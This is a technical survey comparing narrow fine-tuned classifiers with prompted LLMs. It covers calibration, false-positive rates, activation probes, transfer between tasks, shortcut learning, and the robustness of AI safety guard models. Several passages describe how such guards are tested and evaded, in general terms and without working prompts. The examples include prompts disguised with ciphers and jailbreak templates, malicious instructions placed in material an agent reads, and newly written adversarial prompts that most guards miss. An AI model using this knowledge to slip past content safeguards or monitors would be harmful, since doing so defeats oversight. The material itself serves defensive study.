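Fine-tuning sets the narrow model's offset along with its other weights, so its default threshold roughly suits the task. A prompted LLM gets no such adjustment, so some of the narrow model's lead in accuracy or macro-F1 may come from its threshold alone. A developer could set the LLM's threshold with a modest number of labels. Comparing AUROC would show whether the narrow model is also better at ranking.

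The default threshold can make a model flag too many texts or too few. Hu tested six general LLMs and four guard models on 1,398 texts from seven safety datasets, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless texts and missed 54% of the harmful ones. On average, the guard models flagged fewer harmless texts than the general LLMs, but two of the guard models missed more than a third of the harmful texts.

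### Scores that are too confident

A classifier is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its size:

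ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here *n_m* is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. If a guard model gives 80 answers with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 20 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right, its ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for classifying users' prompts and 11.4% for classifying chatbots' answers. Several models, including Llama Guard, were more than 90% confident in most of their classifications. So fine-tuning on a safety task doesn't guarantee good calibration, though it may help. In Hu's test, the guard models had an average ECE of 13% on datasets they were not known to have trained on, compared with 20.5% for the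 general LLMs.

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides *z*, the number inside σ, by a constant *T* fitted on labelled examples. Hu found that the best *T* was 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. With *T* = 9, a score of 99% becomes 62%. Temperature scaling reduced the general LLMs' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it changed none of their decisions, because a score above 50% stays above 50%. It also keeps the scores in the same order, so calibration can't explain why a narrow model has a higher AUROC. Calibration matters when people use the scores as probabilities, such as when they send every message with a confidence below 90% to a human reviewer.

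### Rare harms and low false positive rates

Suppose the company's chatbot receives a million messages, of which 100 ask for help with a serious crime. A classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% finds 95 of them. It also wrongly flags about 10,000 of the other 999,900 messages, so its precision, the share of flagged messages that are criminal requests, is below 1%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms and the precision is about 9%. The false positive rate would have to be just under 0.01% for half of the flagged messages to be criminal requests.

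Default thresholds are far from this range. Hu calculates which of the six general LLMs would have the lowest expected loss from errors at different rates of harmful content. If 1% of texts are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, OLMo-2-7B does best. It would still be wrong about 10% of the time, mostly through false alarms, while a program that never flagged anything would be wrong 1% of the time. False positive rates in this range are also hard to measure. Each of Hu's datasets has about 100 harmless texts, so one false alarm changes the rate by about a percentage point.

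A change that improves a classifier's accuracy can make it catch fewer positives at a low false positive rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested whether classifiers do better when they reason in writing before they answer. One was Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned to detect unsafe prompts and answers. Reasoning improved its accuracy. With reasoning and the default threshold, it caught 77% of the unsafe texts and flagged 15% of the safe ones. But with the threshold raised until only 1% of the safe texts were flagged, it caught 13.8% of the unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

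This happened because reasoning pushed nearly all the scores towards 0 or 1, including those of the mistakes. One safe message's "unsafe" score rose from 9% to 99%. If many safe messages score about as high as the most dangerous ones, a threshold that excludes the safe messages excludes most of the dangerous ones too. Temperature scaling can't help, because the scores are in the wrong order and it doesn't change their order. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning often worked better than using either alone. Reasoning did help in some cases, such as on a set of questions about Covid, where it improved the results of the model QwQ-32B even at a false positive rate of 1%.

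Prompting a model to rate its confidence also works less well than using its token probabilities. When Chegini and colleagues ran QwQ-32B without reasoning, it detected an average of 30.6% of unsafe texts at a false positive rate of 1% using token probabilities, and 10.0% using its confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Such ratings tend to take only a few values, so many texts get the same rating and no threshold can separate them. Users of a commercial LLM that doesn't provide token probabilities may have no better option.

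The log-scaled AUROC that Cunningham and colleagues use for such cases gives equal weight to equal ratios of the false positive rate. If a perfect classifier is to score 1, it can be written as

A = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ D(f) / f df, for f from 0.001 to 0.1

where *D*(*f*) is the detection rate at false positive rate *f*. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts for as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Suppose one classifier detects 40% in the lower range and 90% in the upper, and another detects 60% and 80%. Their log-scaled scores are 0.65 and 0.70, so the second is better. On an ordinary scale over the same range, the first would be ahead with 0.85 against 0.78.

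### Re-using the main model's activations

Cunningham and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with biological weapons without running a large separate classifier on every message. Their training set had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 models wrote them all from a document describing what is and isn't allowed, and the team disguised many with ciphers, other languages and jailbreak templates (standard texts meant to get past a model's safeguards). For testing, they used about 4,000 harmful prompts made in a similar way, some with disguises not in the training set, and 2,500 that people had written while trying to break an earlier safeguard. Many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous.

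Their probes compute the score σ(*w·f(h) + b*), where *f* reduces the activations of all the tokens in a message to one vector. The simplest choice of *f* is the average, but this can hide a short dangerous passage in a long message. Say *w·h + b* is −5 for 990 harmless tokens and 3 for 10 dangerous ones in a row. The average is −4.92, so the score is 0.007. An alternative is to compute a score *s_t* for each token and keep a moving average, *m_t* = 0.5*s_t* + 0.5*m_(t−1)*. The message's score is then the highest value of *m_t*, which is 0.95 in this case.

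Another kind of probe used only the activations at the end of the added instruction with the "cake recipe" warning. Cunningham and colleagues also retrained just the last layer of the large model to complete this instruction with "harmful" or "not". For comparison, they fine-tuned four smaller Claude models on the same data, which required 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the large model's compute. The compute figures in the table are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

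| Classifier | Extra computing, as a share of the main model's | Log-scaled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activations | 0.1% | Below the smallest separate model |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Probe after an added instruction | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% model |

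Retraining one layer therefore worked about as well as a separate classifier that needs roughly six times as much extra computation. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further improvement. The team also tested the large model with the instruction but no training, and reported the result only in a plot.

These results may overstate how well the re-used activations work. The attackers were targeting other Claude models and didn't know about the probes, and an attacker who did might find ways around them. Cunningham and colleagues add that the small models would probably have done better with more pretraining. However, the retrained layer did better on the test prompts than its error on data like the training set would suggest. The researchers attribute this to the large model underneath, which seems to help with unfamiliar inputs. Probes also take little compute, so they can serve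 as a first filter in front of a stronger classifier.

The narrow part of a classifier can thus be tiny if a broad model supplies the features. When a probe like those of Tsatsos beats prompting the same LLM, it has learned from the labels a better way to read the LLM's activations, so this isn't a case of a small model outperforming a large one.

How much has to be trained depends on what those activations already contain. In the cancer study, the prompted answer was almost as good as a probe, so labels could add little beyond a better threshold. In Anthropic's study, a retrained layer clearly outperformed every probe, and fine-tuning LLaVA's connecting network gave 85.7% on ImageNet, compared with 77.1% for the probe. In those two cases, the activations probably held some of the useful information in a form that a weighted sum can't fully extract.

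## When training on other tasks helps and when it hurts

A developer with only a few hundred labels for a task can often find many more for a related task, or for the same task in another place. Training on these as well may improve the classifier, or it may hurt its performance on the target task, which researchers call negative transfer. The extra data can do harm because real models have a limited size and learn from finite data by small adjustments. A model without these limits could learn each task separately and lose nothing.

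*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) reports both gains and losses from adding other hospitals' data when training classifiers to predict which intensive-care patients would die. The study used records from 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each. Adding one hospital's data raised the AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. At another hospital, a classifier trained only on local patients had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three hospitals with the most similar records raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three with the least similar records lowered it to 0.826. These last two differences are small for a test set of 400 patients, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died.

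To measure how similar two hospitals' records were, Shen and colleagues trained another classifier to tell them apart. The better it did, the more performance tended to drop when they trained on one hospital and tested on the other. The correlation was −0.30, so this measure explains about 9% of the variation in the drop. Differences in the patients' age, sex or death rates predicted the drop even less well.

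### Limited capacity and competing updates

A small model may be unable to represent good boundaries for two tasks at once. A word-count classifier, for example, has one weight for each word. If "kill" is a warning sign in messages on a dating app but harmless on a programming forum, the classifier has to use the same weight for both, and a compromise may work poorly for both. A larger model can avoid this problem by using the surrounding words.

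I found little direct evidence that limited capacity causes negative transfer in practice. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) tests classifiers that assign short stretches of DNA to organisms. Adding DNA from a bacterium absent from the test data to the training data made the classifiers worse. The paper suggests that such a classifier is "wasting its finite potential", but also calls this explanation over-simplistic. Alternatively, adding many examples of a new category could make a classifier of any size choose that category too often.

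Tasks can also interfere with each other during training. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the error measure (the loss) rises fastest. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the batch contains examples from two tasks, the program uses the average of their gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, the target task's gradient is (1, 0) and the other task's is (−2, 1). The average is (−0.5, 0.5), so the program raises the first weight and lowers the second. Raising the first weight increases the target task's loss, but the average loss still falls because the other task's loss drops by three times as much.

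Shen and colleagues did not measure the gradients, and without those measurements it is hard to distinguish this conflict from other causes. Martin and Roger documented a related problem, in which one task's gradient is too weak to have much effect. Their training mixture contained far fewer classification examples than general instructions. A batch of 64 contains about one classification example, which contributes one token to the loss, while the instructions contribute about 250,000. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, the classification task has almost no effect on the update.

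Training on a shuffled mixture of classification examples and instructions lost much of the benefit of classification training. Training on all the classification examples first and the instructions afterwards worked about as well as classification training alone, for models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. In a test on the smallest model, multiplying the classification loss by 125 also helped.

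Training on the target task first does not always preserve performance on it. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that training on data from seven hospitals together raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But fine-tuning on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals steadily lowered performance at academic hospitals, probably because the later updates overwrote some of what the model had learned about them.

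### Features that a broad model never learns

Other tasks can also affect which features a model learns. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, conclude that a model pretrained on a mixture containing the target task often can't match a model trained on that task alone, because training tends to keep a small set of features that reduce the error on the mixture. Once a model has one useful feature, learning another that carries similar information reduces that error little, so the model may not learn a feature that the target task depends on.

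They illustrate this with inputs that have two features and can take only four values:

| First feature | Second feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | positive |
| −1 | 0 | positive |
| 0 | +1 | negative |
| 0 | −1 | negative |

Each of the four tasks uses three of these points. A linear classifier can separate any three of the points but not all four, so on a mixture of the tasks, the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest point. It needs only one feature to separate the other three, so a model that keeps as few features as possible drops the other feature.

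Suppose the model keeps the first feature and the target task contains both positive points and one negative point. On the first feature, the positive inputs are at +1 and −1 and the negative ones are at 0, so no single threshold separates them. If half the inputs are negative and a quarter are at each positive point, the best threshold classifies 75% correctly. A model trained on this task alone would learn the second feature and classify 100% correctly.

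Yang and colleagues support the argument mainly with earlier experiments on image classifiers. In one, researchers pretrained networks on ImageNet and then fitted only a new output layer for other datasets. They compared a standard ResNet-50, a single network with four times as many weights, and a network made by joining four ResNet-50s trained separately from different random starting points.

| Pretrained network | ImageNet accuracy | iNaturalist (species) | CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals) |
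|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One network, four times as large | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Four ResNet-50s joined | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |

Making a single network larger helped on ImageNet but not on the new datasets. Joining four networks helped much more on the new datasets than on ImageNet, which suggests that each had learned some features the others lacked. The joined network also gives the output layer a longer input vector, which may explain part of the gain.

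In their own experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the total amount of pretraining roughly constant. Five networks trained for 80,000 steps each and then joined reached 46.2% on iNaturalist, compared with 33.7% for one network trained for 450,000 steps. On ImageNet itself, the single network did slightly better, with 78.4% against 77.8%. The joined network also takes five times as much computation to run.

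Another experiment compared pretraining on misleading data with training directly on good data. Researchers pretrained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to another picture, where the digit matched the correct label 99% of the time. They then fitted a new output layer on data in which the digit was no longer a clue. When the other picture was a photo, accuracy was 81%, compared with 90% for a network trained from the start on the data without the clue. When the other picture was an item of clothing, the figures were 94% and 97%. The pretrained networks had apparently learned less about the pictures because the digits were so useful.

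Yang and colleagues go further and argue that fine-tuning cannot recover the lost features. Their argument assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. That is not always true, as when full fine-tuning greatly improved a general time-series model in the pulse benchmark. They also compare the pretrained model with one that has ample data for the target task. Their result suggests a limit on what a broad model's features can do, but it doesn't show that a narrow model would do better with a few hundred labels. With 21 labelled brain scans, most pretrained models beat a network trained from scratch.

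### Shortcuts that come with a new source

Combining datasets can create a misleading clue that neither dataset contains on its own. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with four public collections of chest X-rays. Pneumonia is present in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection, MIMIC, and in 1.3% of those in another, NIH. A model trained on both can therefore reduce its error by recognising which collection an X-ray came from, which would not help within either collection alone.

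Networks can easily recognise an X-ray's source. A network that saw only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the middle of an X-ray could distinguish MIMIC and a similar collection from the other two collections 99.6% of the time. Networks trained only to detect disease also represented the source almost perfectly in their activations.

Compton and colleagues compared models trained on one collection of X-rays with models trained on two, testing both on X-rays from the same two collections. They split the test X-rays into four groups, by collection and by whether the disease was present, and recorded accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of collections and labels, even though the test included X-rays from that collection. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing from the collection gives the right answer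 and fell in the others, as expected if the model used that shortcut.

The result does not mean that the models became worse overall. An earlier study that Compton and colleagues cite found that training on two hospitals raised average accuracy and AUROC. If pneumonia really is rarer at one hospital, a model that predicts it less often there makes fewer errors in total but misses more of the patients who have it. If recognising the hospital only shifts all its patients' scores by the same amount, their order stays the same, and a separate threshold for each hospital would solve the problem. Relying on the hospital to make predictions becomes more dangerous if the disease's prevalence later changes.

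A common remedy is to remove healthy X-rays from the source where the disease is rarer, until it is equally common in both. This improved the worst group's accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where the second source had hurt, but the model was then better than one trained on a single source in only 33 of them. Balancing also made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second source had not hurt.

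Networks are most likely to learn the shortcut when a new source contributes only one category. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer in microscope images from several medical centres. An EfficientNet trained without any images from Johns Hopkins misclassified 50% of that hospital's images of one cancer and 14% of its images of the other. When they added Johns Hopkins images of only the first cancer to the training data, the error rate for that cancer fell to 7%, but the error rate for the other rose to 71%. The network had evidently learned to treat signs of the hospital as signs of the first cancer. On a test set with equal numbers of both cancers, the average error rose from 32% to 39%.

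Text may have similar shortcuts. *idSCD* (2026) proposes identifying a text classifier's training datasets from its associations between keywords and labels, on the grounds that each dataset has its own accidental associations. Suppose the company with the chatbot adds harmful requests that are all about chemistry, but no harmless chemistry questions. The classifier could learn to treat chemical terms themselves as a sign of crime, and flag students who ask for help with their chemistry homework.

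### How much weight other data should get

A developer does not have to choose between using all the other data and using none, because training can give them less weight. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound on the resulting error for tasks with two categories. The developer has *m* labelled examples, of which a share β come from the target and the rest from elsewhere. Training minimises α times the error on the target examples plus (1 − α) times the error on the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the target task is then at most

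ε* + *B*√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) + 2(1 − α)*A*

Here ε* is the lowest error on the target task that any classifier of the chosen type can reach. The next term covers the error from having a finite number of labels, where

*B* = 4√((2*d* log(2(*m* + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)) / *m*)

*d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. For a linear classifier, it is the number of features plus one. A more flexible type can fit more accidental patterns, so a larger *d* raises the bound, while more labels lower it. The square root that multiplies *B* is smallest when every example has equal weight (α = β) and grows if the developer relies heavily on a small part of the data.

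The last term is the harm from the other data. It disappears if they get no weight (α = 1). Otherwise it depends on the distance

*A* = *G* + 4√((2*d* log(2*m*′) + log(8/δ)) / *m*′) + λ

Two classifiers of the chosen type may disagree more often on target inputs than on inputs from elsewhere, or less often. *G* is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers, estimated from *m*′ unlabelled inputs of each kind. The square root allows for error in this estimate. λ is the smallest sum of errors on the two kinds of data that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve. It is large if the two tasks require incompatible answers, as when a word is a warning sign in one and harmless in the other.

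To find the weight α that minimises the bound, Ben-David and colleagues drop the constants and logarithms and treat *B* as √(*d*/*m*). The best α then reaches 1 when there are *d*/*A*² target examples. At that point, the error from having few target examples, about √(*d*/number of target examples), has fallen to *A*, and other data do more harm than good. With *d* = 1,000 and *A* = 0.5, the threshold is 1,000/0.25 = 4,000 examples. The table shows the best weights if there are also 10,000 examples from elsewhere.

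| Target examples | Share of all examples | Best weight on target examples (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 17% | 48% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 72% |
| 4,000 or more | 29% or more | 100% |

With 1,000 target examples, each should count about three times as much as an example from elsewhere. With more than 4,000, the other data should get no weight, even if the supply is unlimited. This threshold depends strongly on the distance, and for *A* = 0.1 it would be 100,000.

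The figure of 4,000 is not a practical recommendation, because keeping the constants and logarithms from the theorem would raise it above 400,000. Ben-David and colleagues likewise note that their own experiment had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful values. They trained linear classifiers to label Amazon clothing reviews as positive or negative, using reviews of other products as the extra data. The weight that minimised a simplified version of the bound also gave a low test error. More target data called for a higher weight on the target, and reviews of more distant products helped less. The formula was therefore useful for choosing a weight, even though it could not predict the error.

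### Why the bound is loose for neural networks

The bound is far looser for neural networks, because *d* typically grows at least as fast as the number of weights. If *d* equalled the 354 million weights of RoBERTa-large, √(*d*/*m*) would be about 188 with 10,000 labels, which would make the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound has to hold for every classifier the network could represent, including ones that memorise the training labels. Training usually finds much better ones, especially if it starts from pretrained weights.

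Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, examined bounds for unlabelled target data. They judged the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bounds impossible to compute in practice for a neural network, because it requires searching all the classifiers the network could represent. They also pointed out that λ can't be estimated without target labels. They then calculated four other bounds on two tasks, one with images of digits and one with X-rays, and all four exceeded 1.

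Some of the bounds became informative when Breitholtz and Johansson changed how they measured complexity. They first trained the network briefly on part of the data, then measured how far its weights moved during the rest of training. A network whose weights move only a little from that starting point has had less opportunity to memorise the remaining examples, however large it is. This may also partly explain why fine-tuning a large pretrained model on a few hundred labels works.

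### Where more tasks help

The case for training on many tasks is strongest when a model must handle tasks it has never seen. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied in-context learning on tables, where a model receives some labelled rows and predicts the labels of others. They created training tasks from a single table by repeatedly choosing one column as the label and some of the others as features. As the number of different tasks rose from five to tens of thousands, the AUROC on unrelated tables improved from barely above 0.5 to a good level.

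Adding a poor source did no harm in this setting. A model trained on a table about colleges had an average AUROC of 0.918, one trained on a much less useful table had 0.814, and one trained on both had 0.919. When Shaheen and colleagues reduced a collection of 1,732 tables to the 607 with at least 30 features, performance fell, even though such tables tend to be the most useful individually. Removing uninformative columns worked better than removing whole tables.

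This is consistent with the hospital results. A model that must predict a different column each time can't rely on a fixed link between a clue and a label, so it has to learn to use the examples in its context. Shaheen and colleagues also averaged over more than 100 test datasets, while a developer with one task cares only about performance on that task.

Martin and Roger tested transfer between classification tasks closer to the company's problem. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer a question about a text with 1 or 0. The target task was to find cases where an AI agent did something dangerous that nobody had asked for, and the neighbouring task was to find conversations where a user wanted help with a cyberattack.

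Training only on the cyberattack task recovered 75% of the AUROC gain from training on the target task. Other training tasks, such as judging film reviews, transferred less well to this target, so the improvement did not come only from practice at answering 1 or 0. The improvement also remained when the prompt was reworded and the answers were changed to "yes" and "no".

Cyberattack examples still helped when the model also trained on target examples, even when they outnumbered the target examples 14 to 1. One reason may be that each example came with the question for its own task. A model that reads the question can give different answers for different tasks, so it doesn't need one boundary that suits both, which keeps λ small in the bound. The target set was also fairly small, at a few thousand examples, and extra data help most when the narrow model's learning curve is still falling.

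Training Qwen3-8B on one-token answers to the cyberattack question also improved its performance when it reasoned in writing first, raising its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94. Its scores on tests of instruction following and general knowledge did not change measurably. The experiments covered few tasks, and nearly all used a single family of models, so the 75% figure may not hold elsewhere.

### When a classifier stops reading the question

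The same training sometimes made the models ignore their prompts. In one form of this, which Martin and Roger call "overflowing", the model applies a wider category than the prompt describes. When asked "Is this a cyber attack?", a model trained on cyberattacks also flagged requests about chemical weapons and misinformation. It had learned to detect harm in general, which was enough to answer the training questions correctly.

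In the other form, sticking, the model keeps answering the question it was trained on after the prompt changes. When the researchers asked "Is the user French?" about conversations like those in the training set, the model tended to say yes if the conversation was harmful, though it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. The training examples always came with the same question, so the model could do well without using it. CoPE's developers avoided this by pairing the same texts with contradictory policies.

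General instruction training after the classification training largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the classification task. The other tasks help because they make the model pay attention to the instructions in the prompt. For this stage, Martin and Roger used answers that the Qwen3 model itself had generated, so that it would not also have to learn a new writing style.

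Sticking did not show up in the tests on AI agents, because those texts looked different enough from the training conversations. A developer who tests a fine-tuned classifier only on new kinds of text could therefore miss the problem. Finding it requires asking new questions about familiar texts, as happens when a company revises its rules but its users keep sending the same sorts of messages.

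## What happens when the inputs change

Most of the narrow models' wins come from tests that closely resemble the training data. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so both come from the same websites and years, and often have the same annotators. Such a test measures how well a classifier handles similar data, but gives little evidence of how it would handle next year's messages or another company's users. FOMO25 was an exception, with training scans from India and test scans from Denmark.

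Splitting the labelled data at random into training and test sets helps the narrow model more than a prompted broad model, unless the broad model's developers trained it on the same dataset. Testing on random rows therefore overstates the narrow model's lead if the inputs in use will differ from the labelled data.

### Shortcut learning

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not once the model is deployed. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem.

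Suppose the company with the chatbot needs labelled messages quickly, so it takes 1,000 criminal requests from a public safety dataset and 1,000 innocent messages from its own customer-support emails (the numbers are invented). 980 of the emails open with a greeting, and none of the criminal requests do. The rule "no greeting means criminal" is therefore right for 1,980 of the 2,000 messages, or 99%. A classifier that learns this rule gains little from also learning what a criminal request looks like. It also does well on randomly chosen test messages, because they come from the same two sources.

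The company then runs the classifier on its chat traffic, where 70% of innocent users don't open with a greeting. The false positive rate rises from 2% to 70%, and the classifier misses every criminal request that opens with "hello". An LLM with a written instruction can't learn this cue, because it never trained on the two collections.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for the same problem in detectors of malicious prompts, combining 18 public datasets totalling 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a prompt's source reveals its label in these eleven, as it partly did with the chest X-rays. A linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B identified a prompt's dataset correctly 89% of the time.

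Fomin then fitted probes on the same activations to detect malicious prompts. With random splits, their AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested the probe on it, the AUROC was 0.912. The drop for three other LLMs ranged from 0.08 to 0.165. A probe trained on some Enron business emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of a sample of other Enron emails, while a probe trained on none wrongly flagged 17% of a different sample.

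Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. Fomin removed 14 suspicious features from a related classifier and its AUROC barely changed, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. The AUROC of 0.912 also pools the scores of many separately trained probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe ranks its own prompts well.

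On unfamiliar data, whether the broad model or the narrow probes did better depended on the type of harmful input. Fomin compared the probes, each tested on a dataset it had not seen, with Llama-3.1-8B prompted as a judge. Both had a false positive rate of about 4%. The prompted model caught 86% of plainly harmful requests and the probes 65%. On jailbreaks, both caught 60%. On malicious instructions placed in material that an AI agent reads, the probes caught 53% and the prompted model 7%. Rewording the judge's prompt raised that 7% to as much as 93%, but the wording that reached 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

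### CLIP on digits and on changed pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is the best-known demonstration of both sides. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet to predict which text belongs to which image. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with one sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a banana", and picks the closest match, so it needs the names of the categories but no labelled examples.

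CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest narrow classifiers, did better. The OpenAI team searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST's digits. CLIP was good at reading printed text, which is common online, so its weakness was specific to an unfamiliar kind of image.

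The result reversed when the pictures changed. The team used seven datasets that show ImageNet's categories in other forms, such as sketches, video frames and household objects in odd positions. A ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet. CLIP models, prompted without examples, shrank the accuracy gap between ImageNet and these datasets by up to 75%. A reduction of that size would turn a standard classifier's 40-point loss into a 10-point loss.

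OpenAI then fitted a linear classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet's labelled training images. This narrower training raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven other datasets fell slightly. Among those seven, accuracy rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, whose creators had copied the way ImageNet was built.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness to the particular images it learned from, and rules out the size of the training set, the use of language and the training objective as main causes. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether near-copies of the test pictures explained the robustness by removing the training images most similar to the test sets and training again. The new models lost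 little accuracy. A varied training set seems to help with sketches and odd angles even without close matches, but the MNIST result shows that this has limits.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

The CLIP experiment trained only a linear layer on top of the model's unchanged features, a method called linear probing. Full fine-tuning changes the features too, which can do more damage. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on image datasets. Fine-tuning had the higher average accuracy on familiar inputs, at 85.1% against 82.9% for linear probing. On ten sets of unfamiliar inputs, it averaged 59.3% and linear probing averaged 66.2%. Both methods produce narrow models, so which narrow model did better depended on the inputs.

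Suppose, for example, that the correct output is 2*x₁* + 2*x₂* and pretraining has produced the feature *x₁* + *x₂*, so the model only has to learn to multiply this feature by 2. In all the training examples, however, *x₂* is 0. A probe keeps the feature fixed and learns the multiplier *v* = 2, which gives the right answer for every input, including those where *x₂* is not 0.

Fine-tuning adjusts the multiplier *v* and the feature together. The feature can be written as *b₁x₁* + *b₂x₂*, with both weights starting at 1 and *v* starting at 0. Because *x₂* is always 0 in training, *b₂* has no effect on the training error and stays at 1. Meanwhile, *v* and *b₁* rise until *v·b₁* = 2, which fits the training data perfectly. With very small training steps, they end at about *v* = 1.25 and *b₁* = 1.60. The model now computes 2*x₁* + 1.25*x₂*, which is right when *x₂* is 0, as in training, and wrong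 otherwise. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, because training has changed the feature in some directions and not in others.

The example also suggests fixing this by fitting the probe first and then fine-tuning. With *v* already at 2, the training error is zero, so fine-tuning leaves the feature unchanged. On the real datasets, this two-step method averaged 85.7% on familiar inputs and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, better than either method alone.

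The evidence that distortion causes the problem in real networks is weaker. On one dataset of animal photos, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. The two-step method moved both sets of features less than a tenth as far.

The accuracy lost by fine-tuning also depends on the features and the size of the change in the inputs. With features from a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning beat the probe on unfamiliar animals by 71% to 66%. It also did better on two test sets built to imitate the training data. The probe's largest lead was 24 points, when models trained on sketches had to classify photos, clip art and paintings.

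Fine-tuning still has this drawback, but newer methods reduce it. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports the following accuracies for CLIP. The last row shows results for WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | Art and other renditions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
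| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| Average of the two | 82.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% | 75.1% | 47.6% |

ImageNet-A consists of photos chosen because a standard ImageNet classifier got them wrong, so it is biased against models trained on ImageNet. But the fine-tuned model also lost 12 points on renditions. Averaging the weights recovered most of both losses without lowering accuracy on ImageNet.

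### Guard models on new prompts

Guard models constantly face changing inputs, because people who want harmful answers try new requests when old ones fail. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points.

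These accuracies exaggerate some of the drops. Judging by Young's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that rarely flags anything gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on a set with few of them, even if it detects harm as well as before. The detection rates in the table remove this effect. They are estimated from Young's totals, assuming each model did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

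| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Detection rate on public prompts | Detection rate on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 85% | about 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 83% | about 44% |
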